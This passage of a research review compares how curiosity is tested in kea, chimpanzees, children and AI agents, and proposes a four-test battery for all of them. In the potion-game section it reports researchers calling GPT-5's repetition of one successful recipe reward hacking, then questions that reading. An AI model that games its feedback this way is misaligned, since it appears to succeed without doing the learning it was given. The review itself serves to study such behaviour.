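Telling a model to be curious can also have little effect on what it does. Engländer and colleagues took a prompt that already told gpt-oss-120b to explore, then added "Be curious" and a warning not to assume that the instructions described the best approach. The model's use of planted solutions rose only from 29.3% to 30.1%. Telling it to investigate every file raised the figure to 37.1%. To find out what character training contributes, a developer could save copies of a model before and after that stage and compare what they choose to investigate, without asking either one whether it is curious.

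## Giving animals, children and AI agents comparable tests

To compare a parrot, a child and a language model, researchers need a test in which the same result has the same explanation for all three. Identical equipment doesn't guarantee this. A child may look into a box because an adult has just talked about it, while a parrot may do so because it looks into everything. Researchers usually do better to give every subject the same comparison, such as between a box that works and one that has stopped working, and adapt the rest of the test.

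### A box that stops working

In *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025) compared 17 adult kea with 31 three-year-olds. Each subject learned to push a wooden block into a transparent box, which released a peanut for the kea or a sticker for the child. The researchers then covered the front of the mechanism but left a side open. In some trials they secretly disconnected the mechanism, so that pushing the block did nothing, and an experimenter delivered the reward by hand. Subjects then had 30 seconds to do as they liked.

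Peeking into the box could not earn more reward, because the reward came either way. An earlier comparison of chimpanzees and five-year-olds lacked this control. Its subjects got no food when their block failed to stand up, so they had a practical reason to investigate.

The kea peeked about equally often whether or not the box had worked, while the children peeked more after a failure. Smith and colleagues conclude that only the children showed curiosity about the broken expectation. The evidence is thin, because their planned analysis of whether a child peeked in a given trial found only a weak trend (p = 0.084). The clearer differences came from exploratory analyses of the number of peeks and of the period after the experimenter had left.

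88% of kea and 48% of children peeked at least once. This doesn't show that kea are more curious, because each kea had 16 test trials and each child had eight. If every subject had an 8% chance of peeking in each trial, about 49% of those with eight trials would peek at least once, compared with about 74% of those with 16.

The procedures differed in other ways. The children heard an explanation of the box, and all their working trials came before the failures. The experimenter left the children but stayed with the kea. Kea may also just like peeking. In an earlier experiment, kea that had already seen which of two tubes held food kept looking into both. Smith and colleagues recommend making peeking take more effort. They also recommend measuring separately whether the birds notice the failure, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a kea lacked curiosity or noticed nothing odd.

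### Films of other chimpanzees and children

In *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* (2025), Lewis, Ritov and colleagues put a tablet in each of two boxes with sliding doors. One tablet showed two individuals interacting, for example by playing or fighting, and the other showed one individual alone. Twenty-seven chimpanzees watched the interactions for an average of 7.0 seconds per trial and the lone chimpanzee for 4.2. Thirty children aged four to six watched the interactions for an average of 14.0 seconds and the lone individual for 9.7, although their trials were half as long.

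The children were more used to screens, and an experimenter had told them they could open either box. The children also saw strangers, while the chimpanzees saw animals they knew. The first two differences probably affect total viewing time more than the preference between films. Interactions took up 62% of the chimpanzees' viewing time and 59% of the children's, so the species look much more alike on that measure. The preference still has several possible explanations, since two individuals also move more than one.

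Lewis and colleagues then tested whether subjects would give something up to watch. One box now dispensed jackfruit seeds to 16 of the chimpanzees and marbles to 32 other children. Male chimpanzees spent 7.6 seconds per trial at a tablet showing fights and 1.7 seconds at a blank one, while females showed no such preference. Four-year-olds stayed away from the marbles longer when the tablet showed an interaction than when it showed a lone child (11.8 seconds compared with 7.7), while older children stayed away longer when it showed a lone child.

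These results are hard to compare because the chimpanzees' alternative was a blank, silent screen and the children's was another film. The male chimpanzees may have wanted to see and hear any film at all. Time away from the dispenser is also a poor measure of what a subject gave up to watch, because the dispenser released seeds only every 15 seconds. Counting the seeds or marbles forgone would be better.

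### Children and agents in the same virtual world

In a virtual world, children and artificial agents can choose from exactly the same moves. Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, proposed comparing them in a three-dimensional maze and reported preliminary results from young children. The children first explored freely, then searched a maze with the same layout for a sweet. Those who had explored about 22% of the maze needed 95 steps on average to find the sweet, those who had explored 44% needed 89, and those who had explored up to 71% needed 66.

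The children who explored thoroughly may have been faster because they remembered the maze, or just because they were better with the controller. Both explanations suggest that they should also have been faster when the researchers blocked the direct route, but Kosoy and colleagues found no such relation. The researchers predicted that most reinforcement-learning agents would search less systematically than the children, but they didn't report results for any agents.

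In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) tested adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. The 24 adults and 26 children in the analysis learned what the buttons did, but got no goal and saw no score. The researchers scored players by achievements such as making a pickaxe. Adults scored higher than agents with intrinsic rewards for novelty or variety, and the agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions to reach similar scores. An agent rewarded for the achievements themselves did better on most measures than the agents with intrinsic rewards.

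The gap between people and agents partly reflects what people already knew. About 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft, which Crafter resembles, while the agents started with no prior knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues also found that people with higher scores encountered a wider variety of situations and had more empowerment, or control over what happened next. But making a new tool puts a player in a new situation and lets them do more, so the correlation doesn't show that a desire for variety or control motivated anyone.

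### A game that rewards knowing what things mean

In the game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to make new ones, such as steam. Only about 1.3% of possible combinations work. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared language models with 29,493 people. Within 500 attempts, people found an average of 42 elements, GPT-4o found 35 and OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, found 177. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human average.

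People tended to choose elements they had rarely used and elements likely to lead to many others. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Most of the models relied mainly on how rarely they had used an element, while o1 used both criteria. In one Llama model, early layers tracked how rarely the model had used an element, and late layers tracked the element's potential to lead to new ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that such models choose an element before processing this potential.

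The scores reflect knowledge as well as exploration. A player who understands the words can guess which pairs might work, and o1 may have seen this commercial game's recipes in training. The human average also includes people who stopped early, while the models had to make all 500 attempts. A fairer comparison would use invented elements and the same number of attempts for everyone.

### Six potions and a surprise test

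*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examined what people and models try to learn when nobody sets them a goal. The 175 people played a game with six potions, each made from two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After 12 practice attempts at assigned potions, they made 144 attempts at whichever potions they chose, and learned each time whether the recipe was right. They then took a surprise test in which they had to make each potion four times. They received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

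Five language models played a text version 50 times each, with a record of their earlier attempts in their input. The researchers measured how varied each player's choices were by their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{6}p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attempts at potion $i$. A player who tries all six equally often scores the maximum, $\ln 6\approx1.79$. One who chooses a single potion 90% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time scores about 0.49.

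| Player | Success while choosing freely | Success in the surprise test | Goal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept repeating it. Its median test score was 17%, the score expected of a player who knows one recipe in six. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model kept collecting positive feedback from a solution it had already found. But the prompt described a game in which "you create potions", so GPT-5 may have treated successfully making potions as the goal. People may also have switched potions partly because making the same one 144 times is boring.

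Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It learned nearly every recipe and repeated its previous choice about as often as people did. Its choices were still somewhat less varied than people's, and its test scores differed much less from run to run than people's did from person to person. Entropy alone cannot measure curiosity, because a player who picked potions at random would come close to the maximum entropy. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, chose widely but learned little.

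The researchers varied the procedure in several ways. When they prompted Gemini to reason step by step, its entropy rose to 1.70, but GPT-5's fell to 0.04. Telling the models to act as student participants made little difference, and GPT-5 still repeated one goal when invented words replaced the potions and ingredients. GPT-5.4, a later model, used the same kind of web page as the human participants and scored 0.30, often repeating choices that had failed. The text format therefore can't be the only reason people and models differed.

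In the main experiment, GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and developers have since released newer models. Fifty runs of one model are more like repeated tests of one person than tests of 50 people, so a general claim about language models would require testing many different models. In a separate fishing game, Gemini resembled people on all three measures, but the human data were public and may have been in its training data.

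### Four behavioural tests for a hidden process

Researchers can't easily check whether a process inside a language model amounts to curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore suggest four tests of its behaviour:

1. Before acting, the agent predicts what will happen, and the researcher scores the prediction against the result.
2. After a fixed set of observations, the agent's errors on new cases fall by more than those of a similar agent that didn't get the observations.
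3. Among actions of similar value for the task, the agent prefers the most informative. The preference disappears when researchers remove the internal signal that rewards learning.
4. The agent's predictions stay accurate after researchers clear its current input but keep its stored memory. They become less accurate if researchers clear both.

An agent with no interest in learning could pass the tests of prediction, improvement and retention if its ordinary work happened to teach it something. Only the test of choice concerns motive, and it detects curiosity in the strict sense only if the agent has had a chance to learn that the information has no later use.

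Researchers can adapt the tests for animals. An animal can show what it predicts by where it looks or waits, and a one-day delay can replace clearing the input. Removing the signal that rewards learning is harder. Researchers can remove a curiosity bonus that they programmed into an agent, but in a parrot or a language model they would first have to find such a signal.

### A battery of four tests

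The studies above suggest a small battery that researchers could adapt for each kind of subject.

| Test | Animals | Children | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for useless information | Give up food to learn early which of two equally liked foods is coming | Give up stickers to learn early which of two equally liked stickers is coming | Give up points to learn early which of two equally valuable symbols will end the round |
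| Preferring learnable to random material | Press buttons that move a puppet by a hidden rule or at random | Press the same buttons | Open streams of symbols that follow a hidden rule or are random |
| Later use of what was found | Roam an empty maze, then search it for food | Roam a virtual maze, then search it for a toy | Roam the same maze or browse invented records, then face an unannounced task |
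| Free choice of goals | Choose among puzzles that hold no food | Choose among puzzles with no prize | Choose among invented recipes that earn no points |

The best measure of how much a subject values useless information is the share of reward it gives up for that information. If a pigeon is equally likely to choose an informative option that gives eight pellets and an uninformative one that gives ten, it values the information at 20% of its food. Researchers can compare that figure with the share of stickers a child gives up, provided both subjects care about their rewards. To check that they do, some trials should offer a choice between a larger and a smaller reward, with no information from either. If a language model ignores points in those trials, its willingness to give them up for information doesn't show that it values the information.

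As a control, a third option would show the same signals at random, in case the subject just likes lights, sounds or extra text. A false positive could still come from a child who thinks the adult wants them to look, or from an agent that gathers information out of habit because doing so was useful in training. A very hungry animal might refuse to give up food however curious it was, and a frightened one might avoid the signals. Instructions to work efficiently could also keep a language model from seeking information.

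The test with learnable and random material works only if the learnable material is at the right difficulty for the subject. A parrot may need a two-step pattern and a language model a much longer rule. Researchers should use pilot tests to set the difficulty so that each kind of subject needs a similar number of observations to learn the pattern. They should also check that the subject's predictions improve, since a subject might choose the learnable puppet because of a liking for moderate movement. For a control group, they could shuffle the puppet's positions so that there is nothing to learn. If the control group still prefers that puppet, something other than the chance to learn probably explains the preference.

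Interest that follows learning progress should fade once the subject has mastered the pattern. Telling subjects to expect a test could hide this fading, because adults who expected one spent the most time on a game they could not learn. A language model might show no interest because the rule was in its training data, so researchers should generate new rules for each run and give the options meaningless names.

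To test whether subjects later use what they learned, researchers should change the maze's layout for half of them in the second stage. If thorough explorers are faster even in the changed maze, they are probably just better at moving around. Engländer and colleagues planted solutions that agents could use at once, but in this test the information should have no apparent use when the subject finds it. The later task can surprise each animal or child only once, but it can surprise a language model repeatedly because each run can start without any memory of the last.

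Passing the test would show that a subject learned while exploring, but not that it explored in order to learn. A child who expects a quiz could pass without being curious. A frightened rat might stay in one corner and fail, and a language-model agent might stop immediately because nobody has given it a task. Researchers could give such an agent an easy task that leaves plenty of time to explore.

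When subjects choose their own goals, researchers should first assign each goal in turn to check that the subject can achieve it. Dividing entropy by its maximum makes tests with different numbers of goals easier to compare. On that scale, people in the potion game scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 7%. Researchers also need a surprise test, because a bored monkey or a model that answers at random can score highly without learning anything. They should change the order of the goals between trials, since several models tended to choose the first potion listed.

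The wording of the instructions could cause a false negative if a subject assumes that its job is to succeed as often as possible. Researchers could check this by giving one group no goal, telling a second to succeed as often as it can and telling a third to learn as much as it can. If the first two groups behave alike, the first may have assumed that success was the goal. Animals can't receive such instructions. They may also avoid a difficult puzzle because it frightens them, so researchers should let them get used to all the puzzles first.

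Before using the battery on subjects with unknown motives, researchers should try it on simple agents whose rewards they wrote themselves. An agent rewarded only for the task should not give up any reward for useless information. An agent rewarded for prediction error should end up watching the random material. An agent rewarded for learning progress should not, but it should also be unwilling to give up reward for early news of a random outcome, because the news would not improve its later predictions. A subject can therefore be curious in one sense and fail a test designed for another, so researchers should report the four results separately instead of adding them into one score.
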